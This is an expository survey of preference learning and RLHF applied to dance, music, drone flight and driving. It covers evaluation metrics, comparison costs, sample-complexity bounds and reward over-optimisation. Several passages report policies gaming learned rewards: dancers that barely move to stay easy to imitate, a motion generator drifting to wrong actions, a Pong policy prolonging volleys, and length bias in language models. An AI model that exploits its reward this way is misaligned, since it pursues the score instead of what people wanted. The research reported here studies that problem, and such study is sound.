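Some generators take in text instead of music. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DanceCrafter* that ordinary descriptions are too vague for this. "Leg kick", for example, doesn't specify a direction. Their team, which included members of the Beijing Dance Academy, developed a scheme for describing which body part moves, the path it takes, the direction the dancer faces, and the quality of the movement, such as sustained or explosive. A language model used the scheme to describe more than 20,000 recorded segments in an average of 248 words each, and experts checked samples. Such detail helps a choreographer who already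 knows which movement they want, but it doesn't help the generator work out which movement would be good.

### What the automatic scores measure

Researchers commonly score three things: distance to real motion, diversity and alignment with the beat. For the first, a program calculates features of each dance, such as how fast the joints move, and compares their distribution in generated dances with that in recorded ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. For a single feature that follows a bell curve, it is

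$$(\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the feature, $\sigma$ is its spread, and $g$ and $r$ stand for generated and recorded dances. If the hands move at 2 metres per second on average in the recordings, with a spread of 0.5, and at 1.5 with a spread of 0.3 in the generated dances, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The full version handles many features at once, and lower is better.

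Diversity is the average distance between the features of different generated dances. For beat alignment, a program finds the moments when the dancer's movement briefly slows and measures how close those moments are to the music's beats.

A dance can do well on all three measures and still be poor. Suppose a program cuts recorded dances into short phrases, shuffles them, smooths the joins and sets the result to music of the same tempo. The movements still come from real dancers, so features averaged over the whole dance barely change. The dances still differ from one another, and most phrases still land on the beat. But the phrases no longer lead into one another, and the dance doesn't develop or return to earlier material.

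People can prefer dances that score worse on automatic measures. In *Skeleton2Stage* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people recruited through Prolific compared 20-second dances. They preferred Skeleton2Stage's dance to one from an older system, Bailando, in 85% of cases. Yet Bailando's dances were more diverse and, on features of speed and energy, much closer to real motion (an FID of 27 against 64).

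Beat alignment scores were even more misleading. Recorded human dances scored lowest, at 0.229, while the generators scored between 0.232 and 0.661 (some of these figures come from other papers). Good dancers presumably don't mark every beat, and may move off the beat on purpose.

Scoring dances by their distance to real data also rewards them for reproducing faults in that data. One dataset contains movements that are jittery because a program estimated them from video. When Jia and colleagues made a generator trained on this dataset produce more movement, its FID (a measure of distance to real data) improved, but its foot contact became less plausible.

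### How often the scores agree with people

Yang and colleagues tested the automatic measures against human ratings. Thirty people with a background in dance practice had rated 34-second dances from 1 to 5 for their fit with the music, their quality, and their variety and creativity. The researchers picked 100 pairs of these dances at random and counted how often each measure favoured the same dance as the raters.

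| Measure | Fit with the music | Quality | Variety and creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat alignment | 72% | – | – |
| Features of speed and energy | – | 59% | 55% |
| Features of body position | – | 52% | 58% |
| Yang and colleagues' measure | 84% | 77% | 71% |

Agreement by chance would be about 50%, and with only 100 pairs, none of the figures between 52% and 59% is clearly better than that. Two widely used kinds of feature therefore gave little or no guidance about quality. Beat alignment did better, but it was tested on a narrower question.

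The team's own measure uses two networks, one for music and one for dance, trained on real pairs so that a dance and its music produce similar outputs. One of its scores is the share of dances whose own music ranks among the five closest matches. MATHDance scored 25.8% and the recorded human dances 23.8%. Raters, however, gave the recorded dances higher marks on all three questions, with the widest gap in variety and creativity (4.5 against 4.0). The results may differ because the measure and the generator process music with the same network. A developer who used this measure as a reward would be training the generator on a score that is already higher for its dances than for the human dances it learned from.

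### Letting a person choose the movements

*CustomDance* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the artistic decisions to the user, who supplies music and a description of the dance. A language model suggests moments where a new phrase could start. For each moment, a program searches about 6,900 recorded four-second phrases and offers the ten that fit best, and the user picks one. A diffusion model then fills the gaps between phrases, and another program flags sudden jumps and twisted limbs for repair.

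In the main comparison, 25 raters with up to seven years' dance experience read a description, heard 32 seconds of music and ranked four dances. One came from CustomDance, one came from a basic editor without the search and repair tools, and the other two came from Lodge and MEGADance, which generate dances automatically. Raters put the CustomDance piece first 82.2% of the time for its match to the music, 89.4% for its match to the description, and 93.4% overall. If the dances had been equally good, each figure would have been about 25%.

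This is strong evidence for the tool, but not for automatic choreography. People chose CustomDance's movements from recordings of human dancers, whereas Lodge and MEGADance generated theirs without access to the description. Users of the basic editor could also choose recorded phrases, but they took an average of 28 of the 30 minutes allowed, compared with 12 minutes for CustomDance users. The test used only five dances per method, so raters saw the same ones repeatedly.

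A smaller test used longer pieces and more qualified judges. Five choreography experts rated 45 pieces, each 90 seconds long, from 1 to 7 without knowing where the pieces came from.

| Source of the dance | Quality of the poses | Match to the description | Time to make (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| MEGADance | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Non-professionals, from scratch | 5.4 | 5.1 | 117 |
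| The same people with CustomDance | 6.1 | 6.3 | 31 |
| Professional choreographers, from scratch | 6.7 | 6.8 | 64 |

The experts rated professionals highest and the automatic generators well below people with some choreographic experience. The tool helped the non-professionals considerably, but part of the gain may come from the performers, because the tool's library is mostly professional dancing. The experts weren't asked about originality or how coherent a piece was as a composition.

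CustomDance also suggests a way to collect preferences with little extra work. When a user picks one phrase out of ten, the choice implies nine comparisons, much like Gemini's choices between driving paths. Tang and colleagues don't describe training on these choices, but choreographers using such a tool could supply comparisons as they worked. The choices would need careful interpretation, since a user may reject a good phrase only because it doesn't follow well from the one before.

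### Rewarding what a body can do

Skeleton2Stage uses reinforcement learning, but its reward is based on physics rather than taste. Dance generators usually work with skeletons, which have no thickness, so once an animator adds a body, an arm may pass through the chest or a foot may sink into the floor.

Jia and colleagues first trained a separate policy to copy dances in a physics simulator, where solid limbs can't pass through each other. Impossible movements are hard to copy, so a generated dance earns more reward the closer the copy comes to it:

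$$r_{\text{imit}} = \sum_j w_j \exp\!\left(-\alpha_j \left\| x^j - \hat{x}^j \right\|\right).$$

Here $x^j$ is one aspect of the generated movement, such as the positions or speeds of the joints, and $\hat{x}^j$ is the same aspect of the copy. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, so a perfect copy gets a reward of 1. The parameter $\alpha_j$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Another reward keeps the lowest joint close to the floor.

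With these rewards alone, the generator learned to produce dances with less movement, because a dancer who hardly moves is easy to copy and rarely collides with anything. The average amount of movement fell from 0.474 to 0.336, compared with 0.488 in recorded dances. Adding a reward for speed and acceleration raised it to 0.467.

Skeleton2Stage reduced overlap between body parts by 49% compared with EDGE, the generator it started from. Viewers preferred its dances to EDGE's 70% of the time when asked which looked and felt better overall. Removing visible faults therefore made the dances more appealing, even though the system was not trained on human preferences. Viewers also chose its dances over recorded human ones 47.5% of the time. That is close to parity, but the dances lasted only 20 seconds, and 40 viewers judged them on an animated figure instead of a live performer.

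The physical measures also have limits as a goal. Reducing overlap further wouldn't necessarily make a dance better, since recorded dances had about 50% more of it than Skeleton2Stage's. Some of the overlap in the recordings may come from errors in fitting a digital body to a real dancer, and some from dancers crossing their arms or touching their own bodies.

### A reward model for natural movement

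*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), from researchers at Peking University and Huawei, is the closest parallel to RLHF in this field. It describes MotionCritic, a reward model trained on people's judgements of general human actions rather than dance.

Ten annotators watched four 2.5-second versions of the same action at a time and picked the one that looked most natural, pleasing and free of faults. They could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so only 2.3% of the time. Their guidelines listed typical faults, including jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs. Each choice counted as three comparisons, one between the chosen version and each of the others, for a total of 52,563. The team trained the critic on most of these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

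On comparisons held back for testing, the critic's judgments matched the annotators' 85% of the time, compared with 72% for the best existing measure, which checks contact with the ground. The critic's judgments also matched 81% of the time on movements from a different generator, judged by a different annotator. When the team used the critic to score real recordings, the lowest-scoring ones contained faults, which is another reason not to use similarity to recorded data as a measure of movement quality.

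The task was easier than judging a song. In a separate test, any two of the ten annotators agreed about 90% of the time, while Google's researchers and the public agreed 60% of the time on pairs of music clips. The annotators had passed a test on the guidelines, and most people can spot errors such as a knee bending the wrong way.

The team then took a generator that had been through 350,000 steps of ordinary training and trained it for 800 more using the critic. New viewers judged its movements to be better as this training went on. But after about 600 steps, the generator began to perform the wrong action more often. A program that recognises actions identified 98% of them correctly at the start and at step 600, but only 88% at step 800. The critic scored how natural a movement looked, and a movement can look natural even when it is the wrong action.

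It's unclear how well such a critic would work for dance. Jia and colleagues ran it on dances from seven systems, and it ranked Skeleton2Stage first and Bailando last, as their viewers had, but its ranking of the other five matched the viewers' poorly. For example, PAMD came closest to Skeleton2Stage in the viewers' choices but got the critic's second-lowest score. The viewers' ranking is also uncertain, because there were only 40 of them. A critic trained to penalise jerks and contorted limbs could also give low scores to dance styles that use them deliberately.

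### Acrobatic flight from comparisons

A policy can learn expressive movement from comparisons, at least for a body much simpler than a dancer's. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. As with the 2017 backflip, a rater compared short clips of simulated behaviour while the policy was still learning. The clips lasted 1.25 seconds, and each policy trained on 1,000 comparisons.

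The main change concerns uncertainty. Merk and colleagues trained five reward models and used both the average of their predictions and the amount by which they differed. In place of the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted reward of a clip, $s$ measures how much the models disagree about it, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the average rewards are 2 and 1. If $s$ is 0.5 for both clips, the predicted chance is 92%. If $s$ is 2, it drops to 64%. The method also gives the policy extra reward for behaviour on which the models disagree, to encourage it to explore, and regularly retrains the worst of the five models from scratch.

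With this method, the policy reached 88.4% of the score that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with a hand-written reward. Standard preference learning reached 55.2%. However, a program made the comparisons in both cases, always choosing the clip with more of the hand-written reward. Like most of the 2017 tests, these results measure how well comparisons convey a known goal. Each figure is also an average of only three training runs with very different outcomes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

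In a separate experiment, a person supplied the 1,000 comparisons. Excluding ties, the hand-written reward scored the person's preferred clip higher only 60.7% of the time, even though this person had designed the reward. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to put into a formula. This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the problem. The program selected many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed on them, and these were likely to be close calls. Nobody checked how often the same person would give the same answer twice.

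The policy trained on human comparisons flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The rater also taught a second policy to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. These results are impressive for one person's judgements, especially since labelling and training for the loops took under five hours. But the same person chose which version of the policy to fly, and Merk and colleagues leave tests with independent judges to future work. There is no evidence yet that an audience would prefer this flying to what the hand-written reward produced.

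### From a short solo to a ballet

A drone pilot controls four numbers, for thrust and rotation, and a loop repeats every few seconds, while even a solo dancer coordinates many joints. The dances in these experiments were all solos, and the longest lasted 90 seconds, but a ballet can involve dozens of dancers and run for an hour or more.

Dancers in a group also have to keep their distance, exchange places, move in unison or deliberately out of step, and sometimes lift one another. A physical reward for one body doesn't cover a lift, which depends on how two bodies share weight. Yuan and colleagues excluded videos with more than one dancer from their collection, and the duet collection they compare it with contains only about 10 hours.

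A ballet also has a stage and often a story. DanceCrafter's descriptions include the direction a dancer faces, but none of the usual scores measures whether the audience is looking at the right person when something important happens. A step that looks awkward on its own may be right for a character who is exhausted or afraid, but raters who see only the step would probably reject it.

Recordings are scarce too. Yuan and colleagues assembled 41 hours of dance. Professional dancers performed 5 of those hours in a motion-capture studio, and software reconstructed the rest from video. WanSong's base model learned from more than 6 million hours of music, about 150,000 times as much. On the finishing-step view, this shortage matters more than the number of comparisons, because a base model trained on short solos would rarely, if ever, produce a convincing ensemble scene for a rater to prefer.

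Finally, few people are qualified to judge a whole ballet as choreography. In these projects, choreographers and other dance experts checked descriptions, created pieces for comparison and rated finished work. Each expert needed a little over an hour to watch all 45 of CustomDance's 90-second pieces once, but would need more than a working week to watch 45 hour-long ballets.

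## How many judgements a long task needs

Longer works take longer to judge, which raises the cost of each comparison. For the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost $36, not far above the $25 for computing. Labour cost so little because the clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds and contractors spent 3 to 5 seconds on the average comparison. The table is based on the same number of comparisons and the same hourly wage, but with raters sitting through two whole works before each answer.

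| What the rater compares | Time per comparison | Time for 5,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips | 3.6 seconds | 5 hours | $36 |
| Two three-minute songs | 6 minutes | 500 hours | $3,600 |
| Two versions of a 45-minute ballet act | 90 minutes | 7,500 hours | $54,000 |
| Two hour-long drives | 2 hours | 10,000 hours | $72,000 |

Judging the ballet would take one person nearly four years of full-time work, and anyone qualified would expect more than the US minimum wage. Judging the songs would cost much less. A modern song generator also needs far more computing than an Atari game, so $3,600 for listeners could be a small part of the budget.

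The estimate of 5,000 judgements is the least certain figure in this calculation. It comes from Atari games, and the simulated robots needed only 700. The number for a song or a ballet depends on how much each judgement reveals about people's preferences and how complicated those preferences are.

### What one answer reveals

A choice between two works provides at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When nearly everyone would choose the same work, the answer provides very little information.

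Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance $p$ that a rater picks the better work depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two rewards:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{information about } \Delta = p(1-p).$$

The second quantity measures how precisely the size of the gap can be estimated from one answer. It also equals the slope of the curve for $p$, which is how quickly the chance changes as the gap grows.

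For an evenly matched pair, $p$ is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. For a gap of 5, $p$ is 0.9933 and the information is about 0.0066, roughly 1/38 as much. To estimate a gap with a typical error of 0.2, a researcher needs about $1/(0.2^2 \times p(1-p))$ answers, which is 100 for the even pair and about 3,760 for the lopsided one. The lopsided pair takes more answers because widening the gap from 5 to 6 raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which is much harder to detect than the rise from 50% to 73% when the gap widens from 0 to 1.

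Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this effect saturation. Two reward models can give very different estimates of how much better one work is and still predict almost the same answers, so asking people does little to show which model is right. Careless raters make the problem worse. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the lopsided pair reveals about 300 times less than the even one, because a rare vote for the weaker work may just be a random answer.

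Closely matched pairs also have a drawback, because they take many judgements to rank. If 52.5% of listeners prefer one of two songs, it takes about 1,600 answers to be reasonably sure which one most listeners prefer. But choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

Saturation is probably a minor problem for songs from a single generator. Google's researchers and the public agreed on only 60% of pairs of music clips, so few of those pairs had an obvious answer. It's a bigger problem in driving. Almost everyone prefers a drive without a collision, so asking about collisions directly doesn't reveal how much extra delay people would accept for a slightly lower risk. A designer would have to ask about small differences in risk, which are hard to see on video.

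### What the theory guarantees

Sample complexity is the number of examples a method needs to guarantee a result of a given quality. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) analysed the sample complexity of learning from comparisons in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* They count the attempts a policy makes in its environment separately from the questions people answer. They prove that learning from comparisons instead of known rewards need not take more attempts when the preferences reflect an underlying reward.

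Their proof places a program between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the program checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree about it. If they do, it supplies the reward without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the attempt several times with one fixed reference attempt, and the program strikes out the functions that no longer fit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

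$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}.$$

Here $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. It is roughly the number of mistakes a learner might have to make before identifying the right one, and for a weighted sum of 10 features it is about 10. The tolerance $g$ is the largest error in the reward at which the learning algorithm still works, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope, over the possible range, of the curve linking reward gaps to choices.

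The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A car could practise for a million simulated drives without needing more human answers, because people only have to convey the goal. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) similarly attributes RLHF's low need for human feedback to the efficiency of reward learning. This supports the view that learning from preferences can scale, though the guarantee has conditions.

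The true reward must be among the functions on the initial list, and the researchers must know the curve that links gaps in reward to raters' choices. The curve must also have some slope everywhere, a condition that fails if raters never make mistakes. Researchers could then learn from the raters' answers which of two drives was better, but not by how much. They could not tell whether a policy that always drives adequately is better than one that usually drives superbly but occasionally terribly. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in such cases.

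### The exponential factor

The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is never zero, but it shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward between two attempts grows. Wang and colleagues let each step of a task earn a reward between 0 and 1, so two attempts can differ by up to 5 on a five-step task and up to 10 on a ten-step task. The smallest slope is 0.0066 in the first case and 0.000045 in the second. Since the formula divides by the square of the smallest slope, going from five steps to ten multiplies the guaranteed number of questions by about 21,000.

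These are upper limits, and real training may need far fewer questions. A longer task causes this problem only if it makes people's choices more one-sided, and two long songs of similar quality may divide listeners as evenly as two short ones.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of earlier methods, several of which compare each new output with one from the original base model. Once the policy has improved, it wins nearly every comparison, and the judgements no longer help it improve. The paper proposes periodically replacing the comparison model with the latest trained policy. Each stage then only has to improve on that model by a fixed amount, so the number of stages grows in proportion to the reward range.

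The number of comparisons that the paper guarantees will be enough grows with the seventh power of the reward range, so doubling the range multiplies it by 128. That is far better than a factor of 21,000, but still steep. The main proof also assumes that the chance of a preference is a weighted sum of known features, though the paper extends the result to more general cases.

The experiments used a language model with 8 billion parameters and a reward model in place of human raters. When both outputs in each pair came from the current policy, the policy beat the base model 91.2% of the time after three rounds of training. When one output always came from the base model, the figure was 89.4%, and the policy's rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. On new prompts similar to the training ones, the full method won 73.3% of its comparisons, while repeated rounds of DPO won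 72.4%. Choosing a better comparison partner seems worthwhile, but these gains are far smaller than a change from exponential to polynomial scaling might suggest.

Two papers from September 2026 study a simplified setting called a dueling bandit, in which a program repeatedly picks two options, learns which one a rater prefers, and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the total reward lost by not always picking the best option. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proposes an algorithm that picks pairs whose options both look good but whose difference in reward is uncertain. As the program learns, both options come close to the best one, so the gap between them is small and the rater's answers stay informative.

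For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, their guarantee after $T$ comparisons is roughly

$$\text{regret} \le 2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3,$$

again without constants and logarithms. The exponential factor $\kappa$ is about 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. It no longer multiplies the part that grows with $T$, so in the long run it stops mattering. On this basis, Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

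With 10 features, however, the second term is about 22 million, and the first catches up only after more than a trillion comparisons. A program that always picked the worst option would lose at most 50,000 in 5,000 comparisons, so the guarantee is not useful for a realistic number of them. The algorithm may work much better than its guarantee suggests. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, it did better than most rival methods, but the simulations used no human raters.

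Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar separation with a different rule. Their algorithm picks the option that currently looks best, then chooses a challenger that could plausibly be good and would be informative to compare with it. They acknowledge that each round can require a lot of computation, and their proof assumes that the algorithm solves each optimisation exactly.

Other recent results keep an exponential factor or change the goal. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the dependence on one measure of complexity from the guarantee in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), but keeps the exponential term. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the factor by measuring how often people prefer the output instead of how much reward it earns. That is a reasonable goal, but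 a song that already beats a weak rival 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point on this measure, however much it improves.

### Why a sum of clips misses a returning theme

The 2017 reward model cannot learn some preferences, however many comparisons people supply. It assigns a reward to each moment and values a clip as the sum of those rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. When the policy maximises the sum over a whole work, the same assumption applies to the whole work.

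Consider short pieces made of three sections, and let A, B and C stand for different melodies. Suppose a listener likes a piece to end with the melody that opened it. The listener prefers ABA to ABC. These two pieces differ only in their last section, so the reward for A must be higher than the reward for C:

$$r(A)+r(B)+r(A) > r(A)+r(B)+r(C) \;\Rightarrow\; r(A) > r(C).$$

The same listener prefers CBC to CBA, which requires

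$$r(C)+r(B)+r(C) > r(C)+r(B)+r(A) \;\Rightarrow\; r(C) > r(A).$$

They can't both be true. If the listener makes both comparisons equally often, the fitted model will give A and C the same reward and assign no value to the return of the theme. It will also give ABA and AAB the same total, because a sum doesn't depend on order.

When the reward in driving depends on earlier events, a designer can often add some memory to what the reward model observes. For example, the reward for a turn could depend on how long the car had been signalling. The Atari reward model used the four most recent observations for a similar reason. A reward model for songs or ballets needs a much longer memory, because a theme may return after several minutes.

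Christiano and colleagues suggested one remedy in a footnote. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, could base the reward on everything so far. Today's RLHF reward models go further by reading a whole output and giving it a single score, so they can score ABA above ABC and CBC above CBA. Wang and colleagues' guarantees also cover rewards for a whole attempt.

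Google's music reward model was slightly less accurate when it received only a few seconds of each clip, which is some evidence that longer excerpts help. That doesn't show that the model detected musical form, and none of the song experiments described earlier tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to songs in which a theme returns. A simple test would be to replace a song's last chorus with an equally good but unrelated passage and check whether the reward model's score falls.

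A model of whole works may also need more comparisons, because it has more to learn. A three-minute song contains 120 clips of a second and a half, which form 7,140 pairs, and any of those pairs might matter to a listener. Training on recordings first can reduce the number of comparisons needed. If a network has already learned to recognise when a melody comes back, it only has to learn from the comparisons whether listeners like it.

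### Short clips, long clips and whole works

Raters can judge short clips quickly, but each answer covers very little behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons of single frames would have needed many more answers to match one trained on clips.

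Very short clips wasted time because raters first had to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true, so that raters spent little of their time getting oriented and watched no more than necessary. In Atari games, longer clips were often also easier to compare because they gave more context.

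Longer clips are less useful per frame because a rater's answer contains at most one bit, however long the clips are. When a rater prefers one three-minute song to another, the answer doesn't show whether the verse, the singing or the ending made the difference. With clips of a second and a half, the same bit applies to a 120th as much music.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips, whereas people in earlier research had judged whole attempts. By a rough comparison, they collected about 100 times as many judgements as that research but used less than 10 times as much human time. The extra judgements are worth the added time for simple physical skills, but for a song, short clips save time only in judging qualities that can be heard within a clip.

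A designer could therefore collect comparisons of both short passages and whole songs. Five thousand comparisons of ten-second passages would take about 28 hours of listening and could teach the reward model about sound, singing and melody. Another 500 comparisons of whole three-minute songs would take 50 hours and could teach it about form. The total of 78 hours is less than a sixth of the 500 hours that 5,000 whole-song comparisons would take. Nobody knows whether 500 whole-song comparisons would be enough to teach form, but StepFun's song generator improved slightly after training on only about 2,000 pairs of whole songs.

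It also makes sense to divide a work at its natural breaks, such as the end of a verse, a dance phrase or an overtaking manoeuvre. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such divisions with the arbitrary clips used in 2017. The survey describes a system for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in which people helped a high-level policy choose the next goal, while a low-level policy learned by trial and error how to reach it. This required much less data than ordinary imitation. People in that experiment named the correct goals instead of comparing attempts, so it supports dividing a task into levels more than any particular way of judging them.

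### Ways to ask fewer questions

The most direct way to reduce the number of comparisons is to choose them well. An even pair is informative only if the reward model doesn't already predict that it is even. The best question is the one whose answer would change the model most, given the model's uncertainty and how predictably people would answer. Christiano and colleagues only approximated this by looking for disagreement between reward models, and would have preferred to calculate the expected value of each answer. The 2019 survey also calls choosing the most informative question an important research challenge.

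Pretraining the networks reduces the number of comparisons people need to make. Without it, Google's music reward model did no better than chance. Recorded demonstrations can also supply comparisons without further human judgements. The survey describes a 2018 extension of the 2017 system that first trained the policy on human demonstrations, then treated every demonstration as preferred to the policy's own attempts. That assumption is useful early on, but it becomes false once the policy outperforms the demonstrator.

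Ranking several songs can provide more information than choosing between pairs, for the same listening time. A rater who ranks four three-minute songs spends 12 minutes listening, the same as for two separate comparisons. Two comparisons yield at most 2 bits, while the 24 possible rankings of four songs allow up to 4.6 bits. Wang and colleagues prove that rankings can reduce the number of questions, but their proof assumes that separate pairs within a ranking are independent answers. They doubt that people judge this way. Someone who has just ranked a song highly is unlikely to judge an identical copy of it independently.

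A rater could also say how strongly they prefer one work. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) replaced the choice of left, right or equal with a number between 0 and 1. They report higher rewards on simulated robots than with the fixed options. They also trained a simple program on the first answers and let it predict some of the later ones, which reduced human input by up to 30% with little loss of reward.

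This is weak evidence about people, because Cao and colleagues simulated the rater with a program that had access to the true reward. Their formula for the grades also depends on how good the preferred clip is, not on how much better it is than the other, so two excellent clips of almost equal quality can produce a strong preference. The policy may have benefited from this information about quality, which human answers about strength of preference might not contain.

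People may also find grades harder to give consistently. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because raters were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them individually. When a program supplied the answers, comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. Even if the full 30% saving carried over to human listeners, the 500 hours of listening needed for 5,000 comparisons of whole songs would only fall to 350, so the length of what people hear matters more than this saving.

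## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Training changes the policy's behaviour, so even a reward model trained on many comparisons has to score clips unlike those it learned from. If it scores some of them too high, the policy learns to produce more of them, and the predicted reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, and the sooner it begins, the less training a learned reward can support.

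### The Pong policy that stopped scoring

Christiano and colleagues ran into the problem in 2017, when they removed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program gave the answers based on the true score, so they contained no human error. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

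A policy that moves at random misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few wins. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing the ball is bad, but very little about how to beat the opponent. Once the policy could return every ball, it was playing in a way the comparisons had hardly covered.

The same thing can happen with any reward model. Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, but they can give very different scores to everything else. A network's predictions about unfamiliar work may still be reasonable on average. But the training algorithm favours whatever gets the highest predicted reward, including the work that the reward model overrates most.

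### Noise and false patterns

Some of these mistakes are only noise. Suppose the predicted reward $\hat x$ is the true quality $x$ plus an unrelated random error $z$, where both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the average true quality of work with predicted reward $\hat x$ is then

$$\hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

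If the error varies as much as the quality does, the fraction is one half, so songs with a predicted reward of 2 have an average quality of 1. A higher prediction still means a better song on average, so this kind of noise wastes some of the training but doesn't make the songs worse.

Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may have been better among those that people compared, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen trained models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. A song generator could similarly add too many big choruses if listeners had preferred songs with one big chorus to songs with none.

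### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation takes a lot of human labour, because people have to keep checking real quality as training continues. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, optimised against each one, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

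They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured how far each method's output was from the starting model's using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4.

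With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Here $a$ reflects the gain from optimising, and $b$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors eventually reduce that gain. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ for best-of-n sampling, numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The true score is 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It is back to 1.6 at $d = 8$, and at $d = 10$ the whole gain has disappeared. (In practice, reaching $d = 5$ this way would take about 200 billion answers. The largest test used 60,000, for a $d$ of about 3.2.)

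For reinforcement learning, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4. A better reward model with $b = 0.4$ would move the peak to $d = 4.5$ and raise the maximum score to about 1.79. In the experiments, $b$ fell steadily as the reward models got larger. A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more, although the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

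Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold model is the same type of network as the smaller reward models. They may share biases that people don't have, in which case over-optimisation, as judged by real people, could begin sooner. The experiments also used only language tasks.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and related methods. The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with a language model's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

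### Why more comparisons extend the limit slowly

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the greatest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Moving further from the base model helps until $K$ is about as large as $\log M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy. Ignoring constants, the limit is about 8.5 for 5,000 comparisons and 13.1 for 500,000. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 24%, while the cost of paying people the US minimum wage to listen to three-minute songs would rise from $3,600 to $360,000.

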